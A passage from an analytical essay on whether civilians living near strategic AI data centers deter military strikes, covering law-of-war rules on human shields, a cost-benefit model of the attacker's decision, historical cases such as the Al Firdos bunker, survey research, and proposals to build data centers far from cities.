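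The first edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, in 2015, appeared to say that harm to human shields could never make an attack disproportionate, however many died and however little the attacker gained. A December 2016 revision dropped that position, so under the manual such harm can now make an attack unlawful. Air & Space Forces Association's *US War Manual Clarifies Rules on Human Shields* quotes the revision's new requirement that attackers take "feasible precautions" to reduce the risk to shields.

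But the revised manual may still allow an attacker to give less weight to some civilian harm. The attacker may consider the defender's responsibility for the harm if the victims are voluntary shields or civilians whom the defender employs in or on a military objective. The latest revision, in 2023, mainly changed the rules for deciding whether a person or object is a lawful target, and did not settle how much weight to give harm to shields.

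The fullest criticism is Just Security's *Human Shields in the (Updated) Dept of Defense’s Law of War Manual*, which appeared days after the 2016 revision. It accepts that a defender who uses shields does wrong, but denies that this makes the attacker less responsible for killing them. Two parties can each be fully responsible for the same death. The defender's guilt changes neither the civilian harm nor the military advantage that the proportionality rule compares.

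Supporters of a discount often cite the British manual, which says that the enemy's unlawful use of shields "may be taken into account" when considering whether the loss was proportionate. The 2016 critique argues that this passage may be guidance for a court judging a past attack, since similar wording in Rogers's own writing refers to tribunals. A court might reasonably acquit a commander in a doubtful case without telling the next commander to accept more civilian deaths. That reading is plausible, but the text is ambiguous enough to support either side.

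The best practical argument for a discount is that if every shielded civilian counts in full, a state can make its AI project harder to attack lawfully by breaking the law. According to the critique, however, an attacker may count only concrete and direct military advantages, and the hope of discouraging future shielding is too speculative to qualify. A discount also harms the wrong people, since the residents of an apartment block didn't choose to have an AI project next door. *No good options against ISIS barbarism*, an article on human shields, is more sympathetic to attackers and suggests that the 2016 revision may give a legal basis for using force more aggressively against those who hide behind civilians.

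Voluntary shields are a harder case because they could leave. The Red Cross says that they take a direct part in the fighting, and so lose their protection, only if they physically obstruct an attack, for instance by blocking a road. Some experts would also include those whose presence makes an attack disproportionate and therefore unlawful. But an attacker can rarely tell who has chosen to be near a target in order to protect it. People who simply live beside a data center are not voluntary shields, and they may not know what the building contains.

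The 2023 revision reopened a related argument about which side should bear the burden of uncertainty by adding a presumption of protection in cases of doubt. The Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* describes this presumption as a legal duty. The change answered one complaint in the 2016 critique, that the manual denied civilians the benefit of the doubt.

It also drew criticism from the other side. Duke University's *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) revives an objection from the Pentagon's own report on the 1991 Gulf War, that such a presumption shifts the burden of determining how an object is used from the defender, who knows, to the attacker, who doesn't. The Gulf War report added that this encourages defenders to ignore their duty to separate. The defender does know more in the case of a cloud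 data center, since a government knows which machines it rents and an enemy may not. But a bank upstairs and a family across the road don't know either, and without the presumption they would suffer for the government's secrecy.

For a strategic AI project, the manual's mention of civilian personnel could matter more than its statements about volunteers. In the earlier example of a data center at the edge of a city, an American commander might give the deaths of the four staff less weight because the defender had let civilians work in a military objective, although the passage may not cover a cloud company's employees. The wording that allows this discount does not cover the neighbors or the hospital patient. But as the 2016 critique notes, the manual never states outright that involuntary shields must count in full, so a commander who decided that the neighbors were shields would have to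 infer that they still count in full.

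## Whether civilians nearby deter an attacker

A government that puts an AI project among civilians for protection is betting that their presence will deter an attack. Whether it does depends on how much the enemy cares about those civilians and what else the enemy expects to gain or lose by attacking.

### A formula for the attacker's decision

Suppose an attacker strikes only if the benefit is greater than the costs:

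B > M + R + wH

B is the benefit the attacker expects from the strike. M is its military losses, such as lost aircraft and spent missiles, and R is the retaliation the attacker expects. H is the harm to civilians, and w is the weight the attacker gives that harm, whether from conscience, respect for the law or fear of its own public. The units are arbitrary because nobody can measure these things on one scale.

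Suppose B is 100, M is 40 and R is 30. At a remote site with no civilians, H is zero, so M + R + wH is 70, which is less than B, and the attacker strikes. In a city where H is 50, the total rises to 80 if w is 0.2, and the attacker still strikes. If w is 1, the total is 120 and the attacker does not strike. The decision changes at a w of 0.6, where the total equals B.

The weight can also be negative, if an attacker counts civilian suffering as a gain because it wants revenge or hopes to frighten the enemy into giving up. At a weight of −0.5, the costs of striking the city site fall to 45, so the attacker's net gain is 55, compared with 30 at the remote site. It would be willing to strike either site, but if it had enough missiles for only one, it would choose the city site.

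These examples hold retaliation fixed, but a government might respond with sanctions if an attack destroys an empty building and with missiles if it kills dozens of residents. Suppose each unit of civilian harm adds half a unit of retaliation, so that R rises from 30 to 55 in the city. For the attacker with a weight of 0.2, the drawbacks of attacking now total 105, so it holds back. Its concern for the civilians hasn't changed, but it expects the defender to retaliate more strongly when they are harmed. Delaney gives another reason to expect a stronger response: an attack on AI infrastructure may look more escalatory than the attacker intended, because that infrastructure is so closely tied to the rest of a country's economic and military power.

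Sharing a data center with civilians can also raise the benefit of attacking it. If destroying the data center would also halt card payments across a country, an attacker might value the strike at 130 instead of 100. It would then strike even at a weight of 1, provided retaliation stayed at 30. Economic disruption doesn't legally count as a military advantage, but an attacker may want it anyway. Sharing could also raise the benefit by giving a military project better computers than it would have alone.

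| Situation | Benefit | Total cost | Does the attacker strike? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No civilians nearby | 100 | 70 | Yes |
| Civilians nearby, w = 0.2 | 100 | 80 | Yes |
| Civilians nearby, w = 1 | 100 | 120 | No |
| Civilians nearby, w = −0.5 | 100 | 45 | Yes, with a larger net gain |
| w = 0.2, retaliation rises with harm | 100 | 105 | No |
| w = 1, shared site worth more | 130 | 120 | Yes |

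Civilians deter an attacker only when the benefit of striking falls within a limited range. With a weight of 1 and retaliation fixed at 30, they prevent a strike if the benefit is between 70 and 120. Below 70, the attacker would not strike even an empty site, and above 120 it strikes despite the civilians.

### The Al Firdos bunker

The best-documented case of civilian deaths affecting a bombing campaign comes from Baghdad in 1991, when an American-led coalition was trying to force Iraq out of Kuwait. The Al Firdos bunker, also known as the Amiriyah shelter, stood next to a school in a residential area. According to *The USAF in the Persian Gulf War* (Davis 2002), an official Air Force history, word came from Washington on February 8 that Iraq had begun using the bunker as a communications center. Early on February 13, two F-117 stealth aircraft each dropped a 2,000-pound bomb on it.

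Hundreds of civilians were sheltering in the Al Firdos bunker when it was struck. Human Rights Watch put the number of deaths at 200 to 300, while *An Analysis of the Al Firdos Bunker Strike* (West, 2020), a study by a US Army officer, puts it at about 400.

The planners knew about the houses and the school and relied on precise weapons to spare them. The bombs left the surrounding neighborhood intact. But according to American officials, the planners did not know there were civilians in the bunker. If so, those civilians could not have deterred the attack. Human Rights Watch faulted the Pentagon for giving no warning that it now considered the building a target, although the military knew it had once been a civilian shelter, and for not explaining how it had checked for civilians.

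The American government accused Iraq of letting civilians into the shelter to cover its military use. Davis finds the idea of a plot by Saddam Hussein to set up the Americans too subtle to be convincing. An intelligence officer who worked with the planners suggested a simpler explanation, in which nobody put the civilians there as shields. The bombing had cut off Baghdad's electricity, and well-connected families may have used their rank to get into a building with its own power and water.

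### The limits on bombing Baghdad

The United States began restricting bombing in Baghdad before the deaths at Al Firdos, so those deaths did not start the restrictions. Days before the strike, Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Norman Schwarzkopf, the commander in the Gulf, took Baghdad's bridges off the target list. On the evening of February 12, Schwarzkopf ordered that no target in the city be bombed without his approval. The order came too late to stop the aircraft that hit the bunker a few hours later.

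The deaths made the restrictions much tighter. Arkin (1997), in *Baghdad*, reports that Washington then insisted on approving every target in the city. From the night of February 13 until the night of February 22, the F-117s hit only one leadership target in all of Iraq, the air force's new headquarters. Planners asked on February 21 to strike five more but did not get permission.

The coalition still bombed weapons plants and other military sites around Baghdad during those nine days, and it resumed bombing leadership targets in the city as its ground offensive began. The civilian deaths therefore led to a pause in strikes on the Iraqi leadership in Baghdad, but the war continued during that pause.

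The coalition may also have lost little by holding back. Powell thought the bombing of Baghdad had little left to achieve and asked his staff about the value of "making the rubble bounce". Arkin, a military analyst who inspected nearly all the bombed sites after the war, found no concrete evidence that any leadership target in Baghdad was in use when the bombs hit. Ministers had moved out, and Saddam Hussein was meeting visitors in ordinary houses. The Air Force planners disagreed, and one complained that the pause gave the regime "two or three days of slack", but Powell's view prevailed. In terms of the formula, he saw little benefit in another strike, whereas an attacker that thought it was stopping a decisive AI project would see a great deal.

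Public anger doesn't explain the pause either. Davis judges that public support for the war may have wavered briefly but held firm, while Powell and Schwarzkopf's support for bombing Baghdad withered. Senior officers can evidently give weight to civilian deaths even if voters don't force them to. But the coalition became much more careful only after the pictures from the bunker appeared, so a similar reaction might protect data centers only after an attacker had already hit the first one.

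### Human shields in Iraq and the Balkans

Iraq also deliberately put military equipment among civilians. According to West, it parked aircraft near neighborhoods and historic sites and hid mobile Scud missile launchers in residential areas during the day. The United States knew this and left some of these targets alone. The two jets beside the temple at Ur are the best-known example, but destroying them would have gained little. The Scud launchers mattered far more, and for several days in January they were the air campaign's highest priority. Many survived, but the coalition had great trouble finding them, so it is hard to say whether they survived because civilians were nearby or because they were well hidden.

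Iraq had earlier detained foreigners and held some at strategic sites. It released them in December 1990, more than a month before the bombing started, so it is unknown whether the coalition would have bombed those sites with the hostages there.

Bosnia is a clearer case. In May 1995, after NATO aircraft bombed an ammunition depot, Bosnian Serb forces seized hundreds of United Nations peacekeepers and chained some of them to likely targets. NATO stopped its airstrikes. Several months later, when the peacekeepers were no longer within easy reach, NATO began a much larger bombing campaign. But the captives were soldiers, not civilians, and many came from NATO countries. An attacker places a very high value on the lives of its own people, and civilians living near a data center in an enemy country can't expect the same concern.

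During NATO's 1999 campaign against Serbia, people in Belgrade gathered on the city's bridges at night wearing paper targets. NATO never destroyed those bridges, although it destroyed the ones over the Danube in Novi Sad. The crowds may have helped protect the Belgrade bridges, but the French president, Jacques Chirac, had also objected to bombing them.

NATO did bomb other Serbian targets where civilians were present. In April it bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television, killing 16 employees, and a Serbian court later jailed the station's director for failing to evacuate them. In May its bombs killed as many as 87 displaced Kosovo Albanians at Korisa. Human Rights Watch later found some evidence that Yugoslav forces had used them as shields. NATO said it had been attacking a military camp and had not known the civilians were there. As at Al Firdos, civilians whose presence the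 attacker didn't know about gave the target no protection.

These cases are too few and too varied to show how often nearby civilians deter an attack. They suggest that attackers are most likely to hold back when they know who is at the target and have little to lose by leaving it alone. A large AI campus would meet the first condition, because an enemy can count the surrounding houses in a satellite photograph. The second is less likely to hold, because a rival would consider an attack only if it thought the project was very important.

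### Surveys of the American public

Leaders may also hold back because they expect their own citizens to object to killing foreign civilians. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) describes a 2015 experiment in which the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested how much Americans would object.

Participants read about an imaginary war with Iran. According to Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes*, the war began when an Iranian attack on an American aircraft carrier killed 2,403 sailors. Participants then had to choose between a ground invasion that would kill about 20,000 American soldiers and a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would kill about 100,000 civilians. A separate group had the same choice, except that the strike on the city would use conventional weapons.

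*Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a later exchange between Sagan and Valentino and two of their critics, reports that 56 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear attack to the invasion and 67 percent preferred the conventional bombing. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that in another version of the survey, 60 percent said they would approve of killing two million Iranian civilians to avoid the invasion. He called public support for protecting civilians "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war."

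The numbers roughly indicate how much weight these respondents gave civilian lives. Anyone who accepts 100,000 civilian deaths to save 20,000 soldiers values an Iranian civilian at most a fifth as much as an American soldier. If they accept two million deaths, the figure is at most a hundredth. This assumes respondents were comparing only deaths, but some may have wanted to end the war quickly or take revenge. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points to open-ended answers that revealed deep hatred of Iran, and suggests that people who favor retribution see civilians as partly to blame for what their government did. In the formula, a respondent who wanted Iranians to suffer would give their lives a negative weight.

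Sagan and Valentino's team reported a similar result for an imagined attack on North Korea, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump*.

The main challenge came from *The Stopping Power of Norms* (Carpenter and Montgomery, 2020), which asked a key question from the Iran survey in different ways. UMass Amherst reports that when respondents could answer in their own words, most rejected both the invasion and the attack on the city. They wanted to negotiate, withdraw or bomb military targets instead, and many could not believe that anyone would propose attacking a city. More than 80 percent agreed at least somewhat that civilians should never be the object of attack. *Breaking Bad?* (Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen, 2021) found that survey questions about war crimes desensitize the people who answer them. The Iran survey may therefore have produced some of the tolerance it measured.

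The two sides partly measured different things. An open-ended question better shows what people would want their government to do. But a leader who had already decided to bomb would present the decision much as Sagan and Valentino did, as a choice between killing enemy civilians and losing American soldiers. Their numbers may therefore be a fair guide to what the public would tolerate once a government had made its case.

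Neither result applies easily to an AI project. Both surveys were about attacking a city to kill its people, whereas a missile aimed at a data center would kill neighbors as a side effect. Someone who believes that civilians should never be targeted could consistently support such a strike, and some of Carpenter and Montgomery's respondents proposed bombing military targets instead. The strike would also probably kill dozens of people, not hundreds of thousands. Both differences suggest that American voters would object less to a strike on a data center than to the attacks in the surveys.

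The respondents were also all American. In the usual version of the MAIM argument, China or Russia is the attacker, and their leaders have less reason to fear voters.

### Iran's decision to attack Amazon

Iran attacked Amazon data centers in 2026 even though thousands of civilian customers used them. This is weak evidence about whether placing strategic AI projects among civilians deters attacks, because nobody outside Iran knows whether its planners believed the sites were used for military work or whether they considered the customers at all.

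The civilian harm was also of a kind that attackers find easy to discount. Amazon reported no deaths at its sites in March, and the harm to most customers was lost services or data. The strikes might show that Iran gave little weight to failed banking apps, but they are almost no evidence of whether it would have bombed a data center surrounded by apartment blocks.

Iran also had little else to lose by attacking. Its drones were cheap, and the United States and Israel were already bombing it, so hitting one more building could add only a little to the retaliation. A state at peace with a nuclear-armed rival would have much more to lose. Iran may even have wanted the disruption, since it said in April and July that it was punishing American and Israeli actions. In that case, the banks and delivery companies made the data centers more attractive targets.

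A single attack also can't show how often civilians deter attackers. If Iran spared another data center because families lived next door, there would be no damage and probably no news story. Counting only the buildings that missiles hit therefore leaves out every case in which deterrence worked.

### When the attacker fears for its survival

Under MAIM, a state attacks because it expects a rival's AI to leave it powerless, so the benefit of stopping the project could be enormous. Suppose B is 1,000 instead of 100, while M and R stay at 40 and 30. An attacker that gives civilian harm its full weight would hold back only if H reached 930, almost 19 times the harm in the earlier example, so no plausible number of nearby civilians could protect the project.

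That calculation assumes the strike is certain to work. If survival is worth 1,000 but the attacker thinks the strike has only a one-in-ten chance of securing it, the expected benefit drops back to 100, and the presence of civilians can again affect the decision. An attacker has good reasons to doubt that one strike would be enough. The rival might have a copy of its model elsewhere, or finish the work at another site a few months later. The project might also have failed without any attack.

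Retaliation could also threaten the attacker's survival. A government that expects to lose its power in five years may still prefer that to a nuclear war next week. Delaney notes that nuclear deterrence has so far prevented major direct conflicts between nuclear-armed rivals, and he gives fear of escalation as one reason to doubt that China would attack. If R rises along with B, the attacker's fear for its survival doesn't by itself determine whether it attacks.

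In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, doubts that a rival will ever face a moment when it must attack or lose everything, because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. He adds that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. But he acknowledges that perceptions matter as much as reality, so a government that wrongly expected a sudden loss of power might still act on that belief.

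A country's decision could also depend on the strength of its own AI program. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Such a state would have less to gain from waiting, so it would have less reason to be deterred by civilians near its target.

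### Whether large strikes are credible

Some critics of MAIM think strikes on a great power's data centers are so unlikely that having civilians nearby hardly affects whether an attack happens. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), written for RAND soon after the MAIM proposal appeared, made this case, and Mazarr has since restated it. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to launch one.

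The RAND critics also question whether the threat would change a rival's behavior. A state that gives up its project under threat loses about as much as it would if the attack came. It might as well keep going and hope to finish first, especially since a superintelligence could help it block the attack. Mazarr fears that each side would then watch the other with growing paranoia, ready to strike at an ambiguous signal.

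In their reply to the 2025 commentary, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, with or without a policy of deterrence. States that can't see what their rivals are doing and fear a sudden breakthrough will be tempted to attack too early. Agreeing on steps of escalation and discussing what would provoke sabotage could make that less likely.

They also argue that a threat can work without an exact trigger. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone, which weakens the example.

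Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat of attack would force even a rival that kept racing to spend money and time on protection. They say that if it refused to negotiate and hardened its sites, other states would have clearer evidence of its intentions. They consider the projects easy enough to disrupt, partly because the supply chains for the best AI hardware are fragile.

The RAND critics are more persuasive about missile strikes. Mazarr's number may be too high, since an attacker that wanted to stop one project might need to hit a few sites, not hundreds. But even one missile fired from China at Virginia could look like the start of a nuclear attack until it landed. Hendrycks and Khoja show that rivals have the motive and many ways to interfere with an AI project, but not that they would risk a missile barrage against a nuclear power.

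If large strikes are not credible in peacetime, a government gains almost nothing by keeping civilians around its AI project, because M and R already exceed B. Those civilians would still be in danger if a war began for another reason. Delaney observes that attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan.

The critics would protect AI projects by other means. Mazarr recommends that the United States disperse and conceal its AI infrastructure, harden it, defend it actively and build in spare capacity. Frelinger and Mueller also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). In the formula, air defenses raise M, and spare capacity lowers B. If backup sites cut the benefit of a strike from 100 to 60 and the costs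 remained 70, the attacker would not strike a remote data center even with no civilians nearby.

### Spying and quiet sabotage

Civilians nearby do little to deter an attacker who copies files, bribes an employee or slips a flaw into the training software. Such an operation harms few outsiders, so wH is close to zero whatever weight w the attacker gives that harm. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology, and military hackers prepare ways to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low.

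An attacker with several methods available will usually choose the one with the highest net gain. Suppose quiet sabotage would delay the project for a shorter time than a missile, giving a benefit of 60, but effort and expected retaliation would subtract only 20. The net gain is 40, compared with 30 for a missile strike on the remote site. The attacker would therefore choose sabotage whether the project stayed at the remote site or moved into a city among civilians.

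Civilians could still discourage a cyberattack that might spread from the AI project to a hospital, if the attacker cared about the patients or feared the response to their deaths. But a careful saboteur would try to avoid that damage anyway, because a hospital that suddenly loses its records will call in investigators, while a training run that produces a slightly worse model may not arouse suspicion.

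## The proposal to build AI data centers far from cities

A government can also build its AI project where few people live, rather than use civilians as protection. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends this for large AI data centers. It notes that the nuclear superpowers placed missile silos and command posts far from major cities, a principle known as *city avoidance*. If states did the same with data centers, an attack on them would not put cities "into the crossfire".

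### Protecting people and leaving the computers exposed

Remote siting is one of several measures that Hendrycks and colleagues propose for keeping MAIM stable. They also want rivals to agree on the steps of escalation, prepare cyberattacks so that they don't have to resort to missiles, and open data centers to inspection. Finally, they propose formal understandings that nobody will fortify a data center, modeled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed open to retaliation. Under this plan, remote siting protects city residents without making the data centers any harder to attack.

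Delaney's advice depends on which strategy a person prefers. People who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should want data centers in remote places, separate from critical military or civilian infrastructure, so that sabotage kills fewer people and is less likely to escalate. They should also avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, because a rival that can see into a project and hack it has less reason to bomb it. People who prefer the race should harden data centers, invest in training that runs across many sites, and commit the United States to severe retaliation. Delaney doesn't choose between the two strategies, saying the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, and how a future shared with China compares with one that the United States dominates.

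Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, argue for defending the computers. A former special forces operator told them that someone could destroy a key component of a large data center for under $20,000. The data center's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. They conclude that a national superintelligence project would need a new data center with security designed in from the start. They want defenses good enough to reveal who attacked, so that the United States can credibly threaten to retaliate, though they don't expect the data center to be impregnable. A remote site might also suit their plan, since guards can close off more ground where nobody lives.

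Mazarr doesn't fit either of Delaney's groups. He would harden and disperse American AI projects, and also have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's projects. Hardening can therefore appeal to someone who wants restraint, if they think the danger comes from the temptation to strike first.

### Missile silos on the Great Plains

The American silos that serve as the precedent held Minuteman missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missiles on the Great Plains* says the United States had 1,000 of these missiles from the mid-1960s until the early 1990s. It gives three main reasons for the silos' location: the shortest route to the Soviet Union ran over the North Pole, sites far from the coasts would have more warning of missiles from submarines, and few people lived nearby.

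Range seems to have mattered most in choosing sites for Minuteman missiles. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile Deployment and Site Selection* recounts that the Air Force first considered sites as far south as Georgia, Texas and Oklahoma, but turned to the northern states when early missiles fell short of their intended 5,500 miles. In 1960 it chose the plains around Great Falls, Montana, for the first field. The area's low population would limit civilian casualties in an attack or a nuclear accident, and it had roads and plenty of public land that was easy to acquire. The Air Force did want to avoid cities, but it didn't have to give up much to do so.

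People on the plains were still exposed to attack. A history chapter from the Griggs County Historical Society, in North Dakota, describes them as living in "the middle of a thousand nuclear bullseyes". To destroy buried silos, the Soviet Union would have exploded warheads at or near the ground, and the wind would have carried radioactive dust far beyond the missile fields. A conventional missile aimed at a data center would leave no radioactive fallout, so rural residents near the data center would be in much less danger than those who lived near the silos.

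The silos are also a weaker precedent because they were dispersed as well as remote, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose only remoteness for data centers. The Air Force put each silo several miles from the next, so an enemy needed at least one warhead for every missile it wanted to destroy. AI developers instead pack hundreds of thousands of chips into one campus.

### Sentinel's sites near cities

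American officials argued publicly about city avoidance in 1969, over a missile defense system called Sentinel. President Lyndon Johnson's administration had approved it two years earlier, mainly to stop a small Chinese attack. Its long-range Spartan missiles would destroy incoming warheads above the atmosphere, and its short-range Sprints would intercept any that got through. Both carried nuclear warheads. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) recounts that 10 of the 15 areas chosen for Sentinel installations were major urban centers.

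The Army began near Boston, where it planned a missile site in the suburb of Reading. It also planned a radar 22 miles north of the city, according to the Army Research and Development Newsmagazine's *Sentinel Site Set for Boston Area* (1968). Protests followed around Boston, Chicago, Detroit, Seattle and Los Angeles.

In January 1969 several members of Congress raised the complaints at a briefing, recorded in the House Committee on Appropriations' *Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System* (1969). Sidney Yates of Illinois worried mostly about accidents. The Army said a warhead could not explode by accident, but Yates, quoting a Pentagon handbook, said one might. He also read out a 1958 news report about eight non-nuclear missiles that blew up at a base in New Jersey, killing at least nine men.

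Thomas Pelly, who represented Seattle, supported Sentinel and objected only to the chosen site, on Bainbridge Island. The island was a growing residential district with expensive land, no railroad and a falling water table, and Sentinel needed 300 gallons of water a minute. It also had no housing for the 300 civilians who would work there. County officials wanted the base, but on the mainland. In his testimony, Pelly barely mentioned that an enemy might attack the island.

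Two Illinois congressmen disagreed about whether the missiles had to be so close to Chicago. Yates reported that an Army colonel had conceded that Spartans at a disused air base about 125 miles away would protect the city as well as Spartans in Libertyville, 25 miles away. Roman Pucinski insisted that anything farther than Libertyville would leave Chicago less than fully protected. *Modified Sentinel System*, a memo that national security adviser Henry Kissinger (1969) sent to President Richard Nixon that March, helps explain the disagreement. Kissinger wrote that a radar more than about 50 miles from a city could not control the Sprints that a fuller defense would need. Moving the sites farther out would only slightly weaken protection against the small Chinese attack, but it would practically rule out a bigger system later.

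On January 29 the Army held a public meeting in Reading to discuss construction. Lang (2015), in *SMDC History*, reports that 1,800 people came through heavy snow, many of them from out of town. Opponents had organized to fill the hall and shouted down some of the speakers. Three former government advisers then urged Senator Edward Kennedy to join the campaign, and Kennedy wrote to the secretary of defense about the dangers of putting the system in populated areas. On February 6 the Pentagon halted all work on the sites.

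### Why the sites moved

Fear of attack was part of the protest. Critics called the bases "megaton magnets", because an enemy would have to fire on them first and would hit the city too. The Harvard Crimson's *Sentinel*, an editorial from February 1969, said the Reading base made Boston a prime target and created a small chance of an accidental explosion. But the editorial's main domestic complaint was that the Sentinel system took billions of dollars that should go to the cities. Other critics thought the system wouldn't work or would speed up the arms race. Many of these critics would have opposed Sentinel anywhere, and the suburban sites gave them allies who had never cared about missile defense before.

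On March 14, Nixon announced the replacement, called Safeguard, which would have up to 12 sites, starting with two that protected Minuteman fields in Montana and North Dakota. In the White House's *Press Conference No. 4* (1969), a transcript of the announcement, he said he had moved the sites because no system could adequately defend the cities, and that even a much larger one would leave 30 to 40 million Americans dead. He also thought that a heavy defense of the cities would look to the Soviet Union like preparation for a first strike. He said nothing about the danger to people who lived beside the bases.

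Private records suggest that politics played a larger role. Kissinger later said that the February halt was meant "to pull the teeth of public criticism". An aide warned Nixon that Sentinel had no chance in the Senate and that even the modified plan, Safeguard, would lose 58 to 42. Spinardi finds only a slight technical difference between the two systems, and the National Security Archive calls their missions essentially the same. In August the Senate split 50–50, and the vice president's vote saved Safeguard.

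Nixon also had real strategic reasons for moving the sites. Kissinger expected that, whatever Washington said about its intentions, the Soviets would notice that the radars near New York, Chicago and Salt Lake City were gone and conclude that the United States was less likely to be building a defense of its cities. The protest probably explains why the sites were moved out of the suburbs, but arms control and the defense of the missile force better explain why the first ones went to the northern plains.

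The Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that the move would reduce the investment from $6.0 billion for Sentinel to $5.8 billion, mostly because the new plan needed fewer radars and missiles. The first installations would be ready nine to 12 months later. But the Army had barely started building. A government that relocated a finished data center would have to pay to build much of it again.

Sentinel is therefore only a partial precedent for moving AI projects. It shows that officials will move a military system away from cities when enough voters object, and can do so quickly before construction. But the voters near Boston and Chicago were reacting to nuclear warheads, which data centers don't have. Pelly's complaints about water, housing and land values apply much more directly to data centers, and could keep a project out of a suburb even if nobody there had thought about missiles.

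### How the new neighbors reacted

Some people in North Dakota objected to the system, as people in Boston had. Several hundred met in Fargo in 1969 and declared that "fallout over the wheatlands" was no more acceptable than fallout over the cities, according to the Historic American Engineering Record's *Safeguard*. Governor William Guy rejected the idea that he should support the project for the sake of the state's economy. In May 1970 about 500 protesters gathered at the construction site and planted wheat.

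Local opinion of the project softened as money arrived. In a 1974 poll, four out of five residents and local officials said the project had been good for business and jobs, and more than half thought they were personally better off. But one resident compared the troubles of Langdon, the nearest sizable town, to those of a 180-pound person who woke up one morning weighing 250 pounds. Rents there had risen sharply.

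The boom was short. Safeguard became fully operational in September 1975, Congress voted almost immediately to close it, and the Army withdrew it from service the following February. Malmstrom Air Force Base's *Safeguard ABM Program in North Central Montana* (2025) describes how local people in Montana, where the Army never finished its site, recruited light industry and helped turn the project's water system over to almost 280 farms and households.

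A rural county that accepts an AI campus takes on the military risk and the risk that the owner will leave, and it may also stop being rural. Elford Cederberg, a Michigan congressman, warned at the 1969 briefing that people were moving out of the big cities so fast that a site on the edge of one might be in the middle of a populated area within five or ten years. A campus that brings in thousands of builders, and then a power plant and suppliers, can cause some of that growth. The campus would stay away from civilians only if the local government kept new housing away from it.

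### Whether a remote site invites an attack

If nearby civilians make an attacker hesitate at all, moving them out of danger makes a strike easier to order. The defender's planners would then face a trade between fewer deaths per strike and more strikes. Expected deaths can be written as

E = p(D + qW)

where p is the chance of a strike, D is the number of people it kills nearby, q is the chance that it sets off a wider war, and W is the number of people who would die in that war. The numbers below are invented, with W set at ten million.

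| Site | Chance of a strike | Deaths nearby | Chance that a strike leads to war | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City | 2% | 500 | 1% | 2,010 |
| Remote, same risk of war | 4% | 10 | 1% | About 4,000 |
| Remote, lower risk of war | 4% | 10 | 0.25% | About 1,000 |

If deaths nearby were the only concern, the remote site would be better unless it made a strike 50 times as likely. But if a strike could start a major war, deaths nearby would hardly affect the total. The remote site would then be better only if it reduced the risk that a strike would escalate by a larger factor than it raised the chance of a strike. Delaney expects lower casualties to reduce the risk of escalation. This is plausible because a government would be under less pressure to retaliate for the loss of a building than for the loss of a neighborhood. But nobody has measured how much a remote site would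 change either the risk of escalation or the chance of a strike.

Supporters of MAIM can reply that the proposal is meant to make attacks easier. If a rival can credibly threaten a project without threatening a city, the project's owner has more reason to hold back, so no attack happens. This depends on the owner holding back, and a government that kept racing would have made its own project easier to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect cyberattacks to be enough in most cases, and moving the data centers wouldn't make cyberattacks easier.

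The case for remote sites is strongest in a war that has already begun, because each further strike then adds little to the risk of escalation and the presence of civilians does little to restrain the attacker. In the formula, q is then close to zero and p is about the same for both sites, so the better site is the one with fewer people living nearby.

Building data centers in remote areas may also draw fighting to those areas. The Modern War Institute notes that Taiwan is building data centers in the south, away from crowded Taipei. Most analysts expect a Chinese invasion to target the capital or the main ports, but a cluster of advanced AI hardware could give China a reason to seize the south as well. The institute also warns that Russia may find ways to harass or exploit data centers in the far north of Europe, such as those Finland is building in Lapland.

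### What a rival can see

A large building in a desert is easy to find. Hendrycks and colleagues make this point when they criticize the idea of a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, saying that China would spot its desert compound by satellite and respond. In their example, the attempt to win a monopoly is what alarms China, so the example is consistent with their advice to build data centers far from cities. A state that has given up that attempt has less to hide, and it may want its rival to see this.

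Remote data centers are easier to spot. For a state in an AI race, this is a real drawback but a small one, because a gigawatt campus shows up in satellite pictures wherever it is. Location would matter more for a smaller project, which could hide among a city's many data centers. Mazarr wants to conceal parts of the American AI system, which would be harder if every important machine were at an isolated site.

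Satellites can't show what a data center's computers are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilizing projects from data centers that only run consumer services, so that a rival doesn't attack the wrong ones. Remote siting could help if developers put frontier training in a few isolated places and left everyday services elsewhere. A rival could then watch those places and would have less reason to suspect every data center in Virginia. But this would work only if inspectors could confirm that no frontier training was happening elsewhere, because a state that wanted to cheat would train its best model in a city.

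### If only one side moves

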